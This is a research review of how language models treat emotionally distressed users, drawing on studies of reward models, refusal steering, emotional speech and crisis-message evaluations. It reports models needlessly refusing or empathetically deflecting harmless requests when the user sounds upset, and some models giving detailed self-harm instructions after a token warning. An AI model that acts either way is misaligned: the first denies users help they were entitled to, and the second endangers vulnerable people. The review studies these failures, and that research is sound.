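A gap in the preference data could cause the reward model to favour the wrong answers, which would then shape the language model's behaviour. Suppose one candidate answer to the tearful tenant offers only sympathy, and another offers sympathy and the notice period. A reward model trained only on neutral prompts has little data on when sympathy is enough. If it wrongly scores the sympathy-only answer one point higher, it predicts that raters would choose that answer 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning would then make empathetic deflection more common.

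*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had reward models score individual words as answers to a prompt asking for the "greatest thing ever". Emotionally positive words scored higher, a pattern that was largely consistent across ten models. Cheerful words suit that prompt, but a reward model that also scored them higher in replies to a bereaved user would favour cheerfulness at the wrong time.

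A direct test would keep two answers fixed, make the prompt emotional without changing which answer is better, and check whether the reward model still ranks them correctly. No published study appears to have done this, though researchers have tested other changes to prompts. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) tested changes of language, and *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) tested a move from summarising forum posts to summarising news. *RMGAP* (2026) uses language models to paraphrase prompts while preserving the user's preference, and a similar method could produce emotional versions.

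The nearest test is *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026), which used 5,001 Reddit posts to build psychological profiles of their writers. It gave reward models identical answers with different user profiles, and the scores changed, but not in a consistent direction. One model favoured a vulnerable user more than any other profile, and another penalised the same user the most.

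Harry and colleagues warn that training with such reward models would lead chatbots to prioritise or neglect vulnerable users by accident, but the scores alone do not show this. Training compares answers to the same prompt, so if a reward model deducts two points from every answer to a distressed user, the ranking of those answers stays the same. The harm would come from deducting more from some answers than from others. An experiment that compares one answer across several users cannot detect such a difference.

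Studies of counselling do compare answers to the same message. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (Zhang, Eack and Chen, 2025) collected 26,483 messages from people seeking psychological help and had 20 language models write replies. GPT-4o rated the replies on seven principles, including empathy and support for the person's autonomy. Three leading general-purpose reward models then chose between a high-rated and a low-rated reply to each message. They picked the high-rated reply 57.9%, 69.2% and 87.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

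The more useful comparison is between versions of the same model trained on different preference data. A reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B and trained only on general preferences agreed with the ratings 81.7% of the time. Adding counselling examples raised this to 97.5%, and the result for a smaller model was almost the same. The model already had much of the ability before any reward training, since the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the ratings 80.1% of the time when the researchers asked it to choose.

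Emotional wording may not explain the improvement. Responses also earn higher ratings for habits specific to counselling, such as encouraging self-exploration, and the study has no neutral versions of the messages for comparison. Two therapists checked 200 pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% and 85%, so a score of 97.5% partly reflects GPT-4o's preferences. Only 529 of the messages, a small part of the data, concern crisis and safety.

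*PRMB* (2026) tested reward models on longer counselling dialogues and found that they detected blatant mistakes, such as a therapist judging the client, more easily than gradual harm. The models picked the better of two replies 81% to 87% of the time across four groups of bad experiences. When choosing the best of several replies, even the best models often scored below 65% on subtler harms, such as a loss of motivation or hope.

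Some errors on emotional prompts may reflect real disagreement about what helps. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a company report on a companion chatbot, points out that a reply can feel intrusive to a reserved user and natural to an expressive one. A reward model that ranks replies the same way for every user would then be wrong for some of them, whatever its training data. Personal taste matters less when a question is about immediate danger.

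### Reasons to expect transfer

Before safety training begins, a model has already been trained on a great deal of emotional writing. The Reddit sample that Harry and colleagues used gives some idea of how common such writing is on public forums. Of the 5,001 posts, 370 came from three forums where people unburden themselves or discuss depression and suicidal thoughts, and another 1,191 came from two forums about relationships. The sample covers only people who posted in at least three forums, and it is not a pretraining dataset. Still, training on text like this would expose a model to many descriptions of fear, grief and despair.

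New training builds on what the model already represents. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses reward models that add a scoring layer to a pretrained language model. If training leaves the model's representations unchanged, how well the scores generalise to new prompts depends largely on those representations. A model that represents the tearful tenant's question much like a calm question about leases would then score the answers similarly, even if its training included no tearful examples. The paper is less reassuring about DPO, the shortcut used for Olmo 3, because it sets out to explain why DPO-trained models generalise worse as reward models.

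*Mood Matters* also gives the rival hypothesis some support. The internal signs of harm were about as clear in unfamiliar forms as in commands. Training on safety examples written as commands reduced harmful compliance in every other form, though only slightly for conditionals, and the protection carried over fully to statements.

But pretraining data also contain every grammatical form, and the models still failed when a request was not a command. Klerings and colleagues make the same point, and argue that the much shorter training after pretraining teaches models to refuse mainly requests that are phrased in familiar forms. Familiarity with emotional text may help a model recognise distress without ensuring that it responds well.

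Closing the gap may not take much data. If a model already represents the harm, training only has to connect that representation to the right behaviour. In the Llama experiment, roughly 900 varied examples produced most of the improvement. All 16 models in *Mood Matters* were open, and several date from 2024, so their failures are weak evidence of how the newest systems behave.

Klerings and colleagues suggest that training on commands also protected against harmful statements because both state the harmful aim openly. If that is right, safety behaviour should carry over best to emotional messages that still contain a direct request, such as a furious demand or a tearful plea. It should carry over less well when a user hints at what they want or asks about a hypothetical friend, and least well to a despairing message with no request at all.

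## Does the same request get a different answer when the user is upset?

The most direct way to test whether tone matters is to keep a request fixed, change only the emotion around it, and compare the answers. Researchers have done this with written requests, speech and ordinary exam questions. In the written test, distress made two small models refuse harmless requests more often, but did not make them fulfil harmful ones more often. In speech, emotion changed how safe the answers were, but not in a consistent direction.

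### Harmless requests with a distressed opening

Miao and colleagues took 512 requests, half harmful and half harmless, from four public test sets (JailbreakBench, XSTest, OR-Bench and HarmBench). They wrote two versions of each request that differed only in a short first-person opening, which was either calm, such as "I remain composed as I put this into words", or distressed, such as "I feel overwhelmed by anxiety as I put this into words".

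The openings came from six families, each containing eight pairs of a calm and a distressed version. Depending on the family, the distressed version names the feeling, describes a knotted stomach, complains of muddled thoughts, suggests distress that the writer is holding back, lets the distress build over the sentence, or uses short, agitated sentences. The team kept two pairs from each family out of development so that the final test would include unfamiliar wording.

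One person and GPT-4o separately checked a sample of 64 complete pairs. On a five-point scale, the distressed versions scored 2.73 points higher for distress, and the median naturalness score was 4 in both conditions. They found no pair in which the opening changed the aim of the request or made a harmless request harmful.

The team used half of the requests to develop a correction and the other half (128 harmless, 128 harmful) to measure results. The table gives the percentages for that second half. Its last two rows show the correction, which later paragraphs explain.

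| Version | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless refused | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful fulfilled | Qwen3-8B: harmless refused | Qwen3-8B: harmful fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm opening | 17.19 | 0.00 | 6.25 | 1.56 |
| Distressed opening | 21.35 | 0.00 | 22.91 | 0.52 |
| Distressed, mild correction | 18.75 | 0.00 | 17.97 | 0.00 |
| Distressed, strong correction | 7.29 | 0.00 | 7.29 | 2.08 |

For harmless requests, the results fit the hypothesis, because the models answered some requests from a calm user but refused the same ones from a distressed user. For harmful requests, the rival hypothesis fits better. Llama fulfilled none in either version, and Qwen's drop was only one or two requests. The harmful requests also kept their original grammar, so the weakness described in *Mood Matters* could not appear.

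Llama's increase of 4.16 points is small in absolute terms, at roughly four to eight of the 128 harmless requests. The count is a range because the percentages average three sets of requests equally, although one set is twice as large as the others. Qwen's increase of 16.66 points corresponds to at least 15 requests, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

The experiment also did not test the request without an opening. Few people say they are calm before asking for something, and saying so might itself make a refusal less likely. The gap between declared distress and declared calm could therefore be larger than the gap between a distressed message and an ordinary neutral one.

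### What the failed answers look like

One of the harmless requests asks how to write a compelling fictional story that resembles a deception. When the message opened calmly, Llama gave advice about misdirection, authenticity and revision. When it opened with "My thoughts are racing. I feel deeply distressed", Llama declined in one sentence and suggested a mental health professional. Another request asks for a story whose main character uses heroin. Qwen wrote the story for the calm user, but told the anxious user that the subject was inappropriate and recommended a support group.

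The first example clearly changes only the tone. The second is less clear, because a very anxious person who brings up heroin might be at some risk, and it would be reasonable to ask briefly how they are doing. The checks established that the opening had not made the request harmful, but not whether the user might be in danger. Refusing to write the story does not help find that out.

An empathetic deflection is harder to spot than the explicit refusals in both of these replies. A model might tell the tearful tenant that the flat must hold painful memories, that feeling overwhelmed after a separation is natural, and that a friend or counsellor could help. Such a reply is kind, but it doesn't tell the tenant the notice period.

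To find these deflections, Miao and colleagues sorted the replies to the 128 harmless requests that expressed distress into direct answers, empathetic answers, empathetic deflections and refusals. Llama answered 98 of the requests and deflected or refused the other 30. Qwen answered 110 and deflected or refused 18.

The sorting draws on a scheme from *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which classified refusals by 16 models across 14 kinds of harm. Those refusals were mostly explicit and moralising. When the models softened a refusal, they mainly offered a safer alternative and paid little attention to the user's feelings. A kind reply with no explicit refusal is therefore quite unlike a typical refusal.

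For Qwen, the sorting does not fit well with the headline result. The percentages for the three test sets imply 27 refusals, but the team's sorting left only 18 requests without a real answer, even counting deflections. Some replies counted as refusals in the headline result must therefore have contained an answer. The team did not sort the replies to the calm versions, so it is unclear how large Qwen's increase would be by this stricter standard.

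### A shift toward refusal inside the model

Refusals and helpful answers tend to begin with different words, so researchers can measure a model's leaning before it writes a full reply. Miao and colleagues chose a set of first tokens that are typical of refusals and an equally large set typical of compliance. If $g_t$ is the raw score that the model gives to token $t$ as the start of its reply, the first-token refusal margin is

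$$M = \log \sum_{t \in \text{refusal}} e^{g_t} \;-\; \log \sum_{t \in \text{compliance}} e^{g_t}.$$

The margin is the logarithm of the ratio between the total probability of the refusal tokens and that of the compliance tokens. A margin of zero means the response is equally likely to begin with either kind of token, and a positive margin means a refusal token is more likely.

Distress raised the margin by an average of 0.73 in Llama and 3.23 in Qwen. This means the odds of a refusal-like beginning roughly doubled in Llama ($e^{0.73} \approx 2.1$) and grew about 25-fold in Qwen ($e^{3.23} \approx 25$).

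A 25-fold increase in the odds of refusal can still leave most answers unchanged. If a harmless request starts with a margin of −6, adding 3.23 brings it to −2.77, and a helpful beginning is still about 16 times as likely as a refusal. A borderline request that starts at −1 ends at 2.23, and a refusal is then about nine times as likely as a helpful beginning. For a harmful request, the same increase would only make refusal more likely. This may be why distress caused needless refusals without causing harmful compliance.

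The team also looked for the shift in the models' internal activity. A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model would refuse, based on the activity just before the first word of the reply. The best classifier gave them a direction in that activity that corresponds to refusal. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which splits internal activity into many separate features, and picked the 32 features closest to this direction.

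To test whether these features influence refusal, the researchers strengthened or weakened the pattern while the models read harmless requests with calm openings. Strengthening it raised Llama's refusal rate from 17.19% to 32.81%, and reversing it lowered the rate to 3.91%. For Qwen, strengthening it raised the rate from 6.25% to 11.72%, and reversing it lowered the rate to 3.12%. Random changes generally had smaller effects.

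When the user was distressed, both models' internal activity moved toward refusal on harmless requests. On harmful requests, it did not move consistently in either direction. The shift toward refusal is also visible in the first token and the complete reply.

### Subtracting the shift

The correction, EmoRSS, removes part of this movement without retraining the model. The researchers averaged the difference between the distressed and calm versions across the development pairs, keeping only the part carried by the 32 features. If that average is $v$ and the model's activity while reading a distressed request is $h$, the corrected activity is

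$$h' = h - \rho v,$$

where $\rho$ sets the strength. A value of 1 subtracts the shift as measured, which is the mild correction in the table.

The mild correction lowered needless refusals by 2.60 points in Llama and 4.94 points in Qwen. Subtracting a random direction of the same size lowered them by 1.82 points in both models. The mild correction therefore removed only one or two more needless refusals than the random change did in Llama, though the difference was larger in Qwen.

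The headline result of 7.29% needed much stronger corrections, with $\rho$ set to 20 for Llama and 10 for Qwen. Llama then refused less than half as many harmless requests as it had from calm users. A correction that only cancelled the effect of distress would have left the refusal rate near 17%, so the strong version must also remove needless refusals unrelated to emotion. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the correction should not be read as an exact cancellation. The 32 features account for only 30.2% of the shift along the refusal direction in Llama and 59.0% in Qwen.

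With the strong correction, Qwen's harmful compliance rate rose from 0.52% to 2.08%, because it fulfilled four of the 64 HarmBench requests instead of one. Qwen's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 65.0% to 61.5%, while Llama's rose slightly.

The models answered more requests but also became less warm. Llama gave real answers to 112 requests, up from 98, and Qwen to 119, up from 110. But 9 of Llama's 30 empathetic answers became plain ones, as did 18 of Qwen's 61. The tenant would learn the notice period but might lose the kind opening sentence. Sympathy and refusal may partly share the same internal features, which would make it hard to reduce one without reducing the other.

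A simpler remedy, a prompt designed to discourage needless refusals, lowered Llama's refusal rate for distressed requests to 15.10% but raised Qwen's to 41.15%.

### The same words in an angry or frightened voice

Speech allows an even closer match, because a speaker can sound furious without changing a word. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, used speech software to turn 520 harmful requests into 8,320 recordings. Each request had one neutral recording and 15 emotional ones, covering anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness at three intensities each. The team remade any emotional recording unless at least three annotators agreed on its emotion and intensity.

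Ten models that accept audio received the recordings, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply followed the request and gave harmful information. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies. The average weights the five emotions equally.

| Model | Written request | Neutral voice | Average of five emotions | Worst emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 (sad) |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 (fearful) |
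| Qwen2-Audio | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 (sad) |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.1 (disgusted, happy) |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 1.4 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 (disgusted) |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 8.0 (angry) |
| SpeechGPT | 19.0 | 17.5 | 14.6 | 16.4 (sad) |
| SALMONN 7B | 23.7 | 34.2 | 26.9 | 32.2 (happy) |
| Typhoon-audio | 45.2 | 64.0 | 69.0 | 71.8 (angry) |
| SALMONN 13B | 48.5 | 72.9 | 73.7 | 81.0 (disgusted) |

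Eight of the ten models were less safe on average with an emotional voice than with a neutral one, but for seven of those eight the difference was under two points. SpeechGPT and SALMONN 7B were safer with an emotional voice. The emotion that led to the least safe responses varied by model, and happiness was among the worst for two of them, so the results do not suggest that distress in particular makes models less safe.

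Feng and colleagues expected stronger emotion to make answers less safe, and tested this using the emotion that made each model least safe. Medium intensity gave the highest unsafe rate in five of the ten models. For example, when requests expressed disgust, Gemini-2.0-flash gave unsafe replies to 3.27% at low intensity, 6.15% at medium and 5.00% at high. Low intensity was worst for two models, high intensity for another two, and one showed no difference. The team concludes that medium intensity is often the most dangerous. But with three levels, medium would have the highest rate in about a third of models by chance, so five out of ten is weak support.

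The exceptions can also be large. MiniCPM-o-2.6 gave unsafe replies to 3.46% of mildly angry requests and 3.65% of moderately angry ones, close to its rate for a neutral voice. When the speaker was very angry, the rate rose to 16.92%, or 88 of the 520 requests. A test that used only moderate anger would have missed this increase.

The choice of measure could reverse the conclusion. The team also counted replies without a stock refusal such as "I am sorry". For SALMONN 7B, this share rose from 82.69% with a neutral voice to 91.28% with an angry one, which looks like a loss of safety. But the share of all replies that GPT-4o judged unsafe fell from 34.23% to 22.31%. Many replies evidently neither refused nor gave useful help with the harmful request.

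The study used only harmful requests, so it cannot show whether an upset voice causes needless refusals, which were the main effect in the written test.

### Exam questions and medical advice

Emotional wording has very little effect on how models perform on many ordinary tasks. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put short emotional sentences, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!", before questions from six standard tests. On grade-school maths problems, four models scored between 93.9% and 95.0% without the added sentence. With it, three stayed within half a point of their original scores for all six emotions, and the fourth dropped by at most 1.8 points.

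Strengthening the wording from "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid" made little further difference to scores on a medical exam. Sentences written by people gave much the same results as those written by GPT-4o, which suggests that machine-written emotion did not cause the small effects. Results varied most on a test about everyday social situations, where the same emotion could raise one model's score and lower another's.

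When the team also paraphrased the maths problems, accuracy fell further, to between 86.7% and 93.5% depending on the model and emotion. This is another reason to keep the request's wording unchanged when testing the effect of emotion.

A maths problem has the same answer whatever the user feels, and the model does not have to decide whether to help. Tests of needless refusal mostly use harmless requests that look dangerous, so a small influence can change whether the model refuses. Zhao and colleagues warn that emotion may have larger effects in safety-sensitive conversations.

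The effects were larger in medical triage, which requires a judgement of risk. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether patients could manage at home, should see a clinician in person, or needed a test or referral. GPT-4o rewrote the patient's description in 295 cases to make it more emotional or colloquial. The study treated the majority view of three physicians on the original version as the correct answer.

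GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time on the original cases, slightly more often than the physicians. The emotional rewrite lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.11 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.91 points. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, was less accurate on the original cases, but no rewrite lowered its accuracy by more than 3.62 points.

A more emotional description can contain real medical information, in which case the advice should change. To allow for this, the team looked only at cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after the rewrite. No physician saw two versions of the same case. The physicians' average accuracy on these cases changed by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0. These figures average over two changes of tone and two changes to the patient's gender, so they do not isolate the effect of emotion.

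This is a better test of a tone-only change than asking raters whether two messages mean the same thing, because it shows whether experts would act differently. However, a physician might still see extra urgency in a message without changing a yes-or-no recommendation. The emotional versions also included slang, which may account for part of the loss.

Models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and rewrites often made this worse. This resembles the extra caution in the refusal test, although a patient sent to an unnecessary appointment still has a way to get help.

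### The user's emotion and emotion induced in the model

*FreakOut-LLM* (Miao et al., 2026) reports the opposite danger, that exposing a model to stressful material can make it fulfil more harmful requests. The studies may disagree partly because they use the word "emotion" differently.

In the tests with written openings, the user reports a feeling. In other experiments, researchers change the model's internal activity directly and keep the user's message the same. They call the result an emotional state because the pattern of activity corresponds to emotional language, but the term does not imply that the model feels anything.

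Sun, Yan and colleagues (*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, 2026) found internal directions for valence (pleasantness) and arousal (agitation) in three models. Lowering arousal in Llama-3.1-8B raised its refusals of harmful requests from 86.5% to 93.5%, and raising arousal by the same amount cut them to 59.5%. Lowering arousal also increased refusals of harmless requests. At the strongest setting, refusals of harmless questions that look dangerous rose from 20% to 86%, but such strong interventions also made much of the output abnormal.

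This seems to conflict with the written test, in which agitated users received more refusals. But the same study found that negative emotional sentences in a prompt moved the model's activity toward lower arousal as well as lower valence. The sentence that caused the largest shift increased refusals by 30%. So a message describing panic may push a model toward the state in which it refuses more.

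The internal arousal direction also correlates only weakly with human ratings of arousal, at most 0.23 across 44,728 words, compared with 0.71 for valence. Researchers therefore cannot use how agitated a writer sounds to predict whether a message will raise or lower refusals.

The researchers propose that these effects work through particular words. The phrase "I can't" appeared in 77.1% of Llama's refusals and in none of its compliant replies. Before a reply began, the researchers recorded the model's scores for 21 words typical of refusing or complying, then held those scores fixed as it wrote. Refusals fell from 86.5% to 26.0%. Fixing the scores of 21 random words in the same way had no effect.

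On this account, an emotional context makes some opening words more likely, and these then lead the model to refuse or answer. "Sorry" is typical of refusals, but it is also a natural way to begin a reply to someone grieving. If "sorry" was mostly followed by a refusal in a model's training data, a sympathetic opening could lead to a refusal. Nobody has tested this directly, though it would fit the loss of empathetic answers under EmoRSS.

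Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, also changed internal activity without changing the prompt. In Qwen3-8B, a moderate shift toward unpleasant feeling reduced the probability of harmful, biased or false output on harmful requests by 52.7%. A moderate shift toward calm reduced it by 21.7%, which agrees with the Llama result for arousal. Raising a third dimension, dominance (a sense of control), also reduced risk, though part of that reduction may come from generic replies such as "I cannot answer", which became common under strong dominance.

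The requests in these safety experiments did not come from distressed users, so the experiments show how emotion could affect refusal but not how often a real user's distress affects it.

A model can also sound distressed itself. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) reliably elicited such replies from Google's Gemma and Gemini models. It raises the concern that training could suppress the emotional wording without removing the internal state behind it. This is a separate problem from how a model treats upset users, because a model that sounds distressed after repeated frustration may still answer a grieving user well.

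The conflicting results are easier to reconcile if emotion can make a model either more or less likely to refuse. More refusal mainly worsens answers to harmless requests, while less refusal mainly increases compliance with harmful ones. An experiment needs to include both types of request to tell whether a model has become less safe, more cautious or just less able to distinguish between the two types.

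### Small models and artificial distress

The main evidence on harmless requests comes from two models with 8 billion parameters each, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The audio and triage studies include some larger or commercial models, but none is among today's strongest. A more capable model might separate a user's feelings from the request more reliably, and it might have had more training on conversations with distressed users.

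The distress in these tests is also artificial. A template such as "I feel overwhelmed" gives no reason for the feeling and is unrelated to the request, whereas the tearful tenant's distress is the reason for asking. That context could reduce refusals by making the harmless purpose clearer, or it could add more of the words that lead a model to recommend a counsellor. Tests that use templates cannot measure which effect would be stronger.

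Each test also ended after one reply, so the refusal rate doesn't show whether users would eventually get an answer. A tenant who receives only sympathy might get the notice period by asking again, which would make the deflection an annoyance, but someone who was already reluctant to ask might give up.

None of these tests varies the training data, so they cannot show that safety training on calm messages caused the failures. Two other studies did vary training, but they changed the tone of the model's answers. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to sound warmer and found that their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warm models were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, particularly when the message expressed sadness.

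Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, questioned whether warmth was to blame. They trained models on 15,870 conversations with either the original answers or warmer versions. Training on the original answers also reduced performance on many tests, often by as much as training on the warm ones. On a test of harmful requests, Llama gave safe replies 84% of the time after training on the original answers and 79% after training on the warm ones. For Qwen, the figures were 87% and 89%. Extra training can therefore change safety behaviour even without changing the tone.

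When users were distressed, needless refusals increased four times as much for Qwen3-8B as for Llama-3.1-8B. This could be because one model's training data included more distressed users, but many other differences between the models could also explain it.

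## How do models respond to a single message that discloses a crisis?

In the matched tests, the right answer stayed the same whatever the user felt. When a message discloses a crisis, the right reply changes, and there may be no request to fulfil or refuse. Researchers therefore compare the reply with what clinicians would want. Most models now rarely give plainly harmful replies to people who say outright that they are suicidal. They do worse when a message only hints at danger, and some respond badly to a crisis even though they can identify one when asked.

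### What clinicians look for

For *Evaluating the clinical safety of large language models* (Santos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), four licensed clinicians defined a minimally adequate reply as one that names the danger, expresses concern, encourages the person to seek help, gives a specific resource such as a crisis line, and invites the person to keep talking about the problem.

*Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar list, which 20 practising counsellors reviewed and endorsed. The list also includes a practical way to manage the feelings and a direct question about suicide, self-harm or violence. Santos and colleagues leave that question out, and note that a model which gathers details of someone's intentions or plans could stray into clinical assessment.

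Goel and colleagues worked with clinicians to develop a protocol that adjusts the model's reply to the level of concern. At the highest level, the model puts immediate safety first and directs the person to crisis services and people they trust. At the middle level, it validates the person's feelings, checks directly whether they are safe and encourages them to seek support. At the lowest level, it responds with empathy and avoids needless escalation.

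Experts disagree most about whether the model should keep talking. Santos and colleagues argue that it should, because an open question signals support, may reveal more about the risk and gives a human time to step in. But half of the ten therapist guidelines and manuals reviewed in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) call for hospitalising a client when necessary, which a chatbot cannot do. The paper concludes that language models should not replace therapists. A chatbot that keeps the conversation going could delay contact with someone who can act. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* treats sudden withdrawal as a possible hazard too and leaves open when a model should disengage.

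Santos and colleagues tested six models with messages describing dangers that would oblige an American therapist to assess the risk before going on with therapy, such as threats of suicide or violence, domestic abuse and psychosis. Few of the models regularly gave a crisis line and invited the user to continue in the same reply. Grok invited the user to continue in 83% of the scored replies but never gave a specific resource. ChatGPT always expressed empathy and encouraged the user to seek help, but it named the danger less than half the time and never invited the user to say more. Claude came closest to meeting all five criteria, with an average score of 0.88 out of 1.

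The team scored only 30 replies per model. Its scores for individual behaviours are multiples of one sixth, so each may be based on as few as six replies.

### How often replies are harmful

Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Between Help and Harm*. They gathered 239,606 messages about mental health from 12 public datasets, including counselling transcripts, support forums and synthetic conversations. They drew 2,252 of these at random, using 206 to check their methods and 2,046 to test models.

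The team sorted the messages into six kinds of crisis and a no-crisis category. A language model, gpt-4o-mini, labelled each test message three times, and the team dropped two messages that got three different labels. Of the rest, 380 were about suicidal thoughts, 177 about an anxiety crisis, 139 about self-harm, 77 about substance abuse or withdrawal, 21 about violent thoughts and 19 about risk-taking. The other 1,231, or 60%, showed no crisis.

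Five models answered every message three times, with no instructions beyond the message. Psychologists, practitioners and academics with lived experience of mental health problems had written a guide for each kind of crisis, for scoring replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). GPT-4o-mini then used these guides to score each reply three times.

| Model | Average score | Harmful replies, all messages (%) | Harmful replies, self-harm messages (%) |
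|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | 4.94 | 0.26 | at most 1.2 |
| deepseek-v3.2 | 4.92 | 0.51 | 1.92 |
| grok-4-fast | 4.75 | 2.79 | 17.51 |
| llama-4-scout | 4.72 | 0.80 | 4.80 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 4.55 | 0.47 | 2.88 |

The rates for all messages look low partly because most of the messages showed no crisis. The category figures imply that 6% to 7% of grok-4-fast's replies to crisis messages were harmful, more than twice its overall rate. Its rate for suicidal thoughts was 6.40%, compared with 0.35% (four of 1,140 replies) for gpt-5-nano. Across the models, self-harm produced the most harmful or inappropriate replies, followed by suicidal thoughts. Most models did best on anxiety and substance abuse.

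Average scores can also mislead. Grok-4-fast has a higher average than gpt-4o-mini but gave about six times as many harmful replies. Gpt-4o-mini often apologised to people in crisis, said it could not provide the help they needed, and suggested a professional. Such replies usually scored 3. About 27% of its replies to suicidal messages and 18% of those to self-harm messages received middling scores. Grok-4-fast was more likely to comply, giving a brief warning and then detailed instructions for the harmful act.

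Rates for the rarest categories are unreliable. For example, 5.26% of gpt-5-nano's replies about risk-taking scored in the lowest band, but that is three replies out of 57, and all three could be answers to the same message.

The scores are also uncertain because gpt-4o-mini labelled the messages, judged the replies and was one of the models tested. In 84% of cases, its score was within one point of a human rater's, compared with 95% between two human raters. It did not consistently score higher or lower than the humans. But it received the crisis label with each reply, so a wrong label could lead it to apply the wrong part of the guide.

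The scores may also miss practical problems. The models often gave generic or American helplines, even though the team ran the tests outside the United States. Someone in Spain who calls an American number may reach nobody and could lose trust in the chatbot's other advice.

### When the danger is only implied

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that all five models had difficulty with indirect messages, such as when a person in acute distress asks for facts about a dangerous method without explaining why. The models were more likely to give neutral, technically accurate answers to these messages, with little or no attempt to find out whether the person was safe. The team based this finding on its reading of the replies, and its published rates do not separate direct messages from indirect ones.

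Some of these questions are also innocent. One message in the test set asks how to cause ringing in someone's ears, and gpt-4o-mini classified it as a sign of violent thoughts, but the person could be curious about tinnitus. If a model treated every such question as a crisis, it would refuse or deflect many harmless requests.

In one test by Moore and colleagues, a user mentions losing their job and then asks about bridges. A tourist could ask the same question, but the job loss makes the danger easier to infer. Although it does not prove that the user is suicidal, it is a reason to ask how they are before giving the facts. This is risk-changing emotion, as in the painkiller example, and a model that answers as it would answer a tourist has missed the risk.

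Moore and colleagues tested how models respond to suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations and mania. They found that models, including gpt-4o, failed to respond appropriately to a variety of conditions, and that larger and newer models had the same problem. The models failed even though the team had added the principles from its review of clinical guidelines to their instructions to get the best performance it could. But the tests covered models available in April 2025, and the team stresses that the tests are not a benchmark, since they cover only part of what good care requires.

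### Noticing a crisis and acting on it

A model might answer a crisis message badly because it doesn't recognise the crisis, or because it recognises the crisis but responds poorly. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues tested both recognition and response. Four experts and three of the models classified the same 206 messages, and the team measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

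The experts agreed with one another only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.55. The models' average agreement with the experts was slightly higher, at 0.65 for gpt-4o-mini, 0.63 for gpt-5-nano and 0.58 for llama-4-scout. Most disagreements were about whether a message showed a crisis. When one expert chose "anxiety crisis", another chose "no crisis" about half the time.

GPT-4o-mini was therefore the best of the three at classifying messages, but its replies had the lowest average score of all five models. In one published example, it classified a question as a sign of self-harm, but when it received the same question as an ordinary message, it answered with a neutral list of facts. As the judge, it then gave that answer 2 out of 5.

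However, classifying a message on request is easier than detecting a crisis unprompted. The classification prompt included a description of each kind of crisis and an instruction to choose one, but ordinary users give no such cue. Gpt-4o-mini may have been able to identify the danger when asked to classify the message, yet missed it when writing its reply.

The labelling experiment by Goel and colleagues helps to separate the two explanations. On the Reddit posts, the labels made flagged faults significantly more common in four of the eight models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and significantly less common in none. If failure to notice were the main problem, the labels should have improved the replies.

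Gemma-3-27B's replies tended to be more attentive but less accurate when it received labels with posts from X. The share flagged for inattention fell from 11.9% to 6.2%, while the share flagged for inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. The errors included irrelevant or unreliable support services and inappropriate advice to escalate.

With both the clinicians' protocol and the labels, 1.9% to 3.3% of replies to the Reddit posts had a flagged fault, compared with 17.8% to 63.9% without either. Most of the improvement came from the protocol alone. The team's analysis of the models' internal activity suggests that the protocol improved the replies in other ways besides reducing refusals.

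These results suggest that the models could write better replies but did not by default. Part of the improvement may come from overlap between the protocol's instructions and the faults the judge looked for. The Reddit labels also listed themes such as loneliness or feeling like a burden, so they were not a plain warning that the writer might be in danger. Even so, the experiment is evidence that a model needs to know how to respond to a crisis as well as recognise it.

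### Evidence in Chinese

Cai and colleagues created PsyCrisis, a set of 608 messages from Chinese counselling platforms and social media. Of these, 289 express suicidal intent, 115 describe non-suicidal self-harm, and 204 express despair or a loss of meaning. GPT-4o judged whether replies from four models met each of five criteria.

| Model | Total out of 5 | Empathy | Exploring concerns | Suggesting outside help |
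|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3.86 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 3.25 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.93 |

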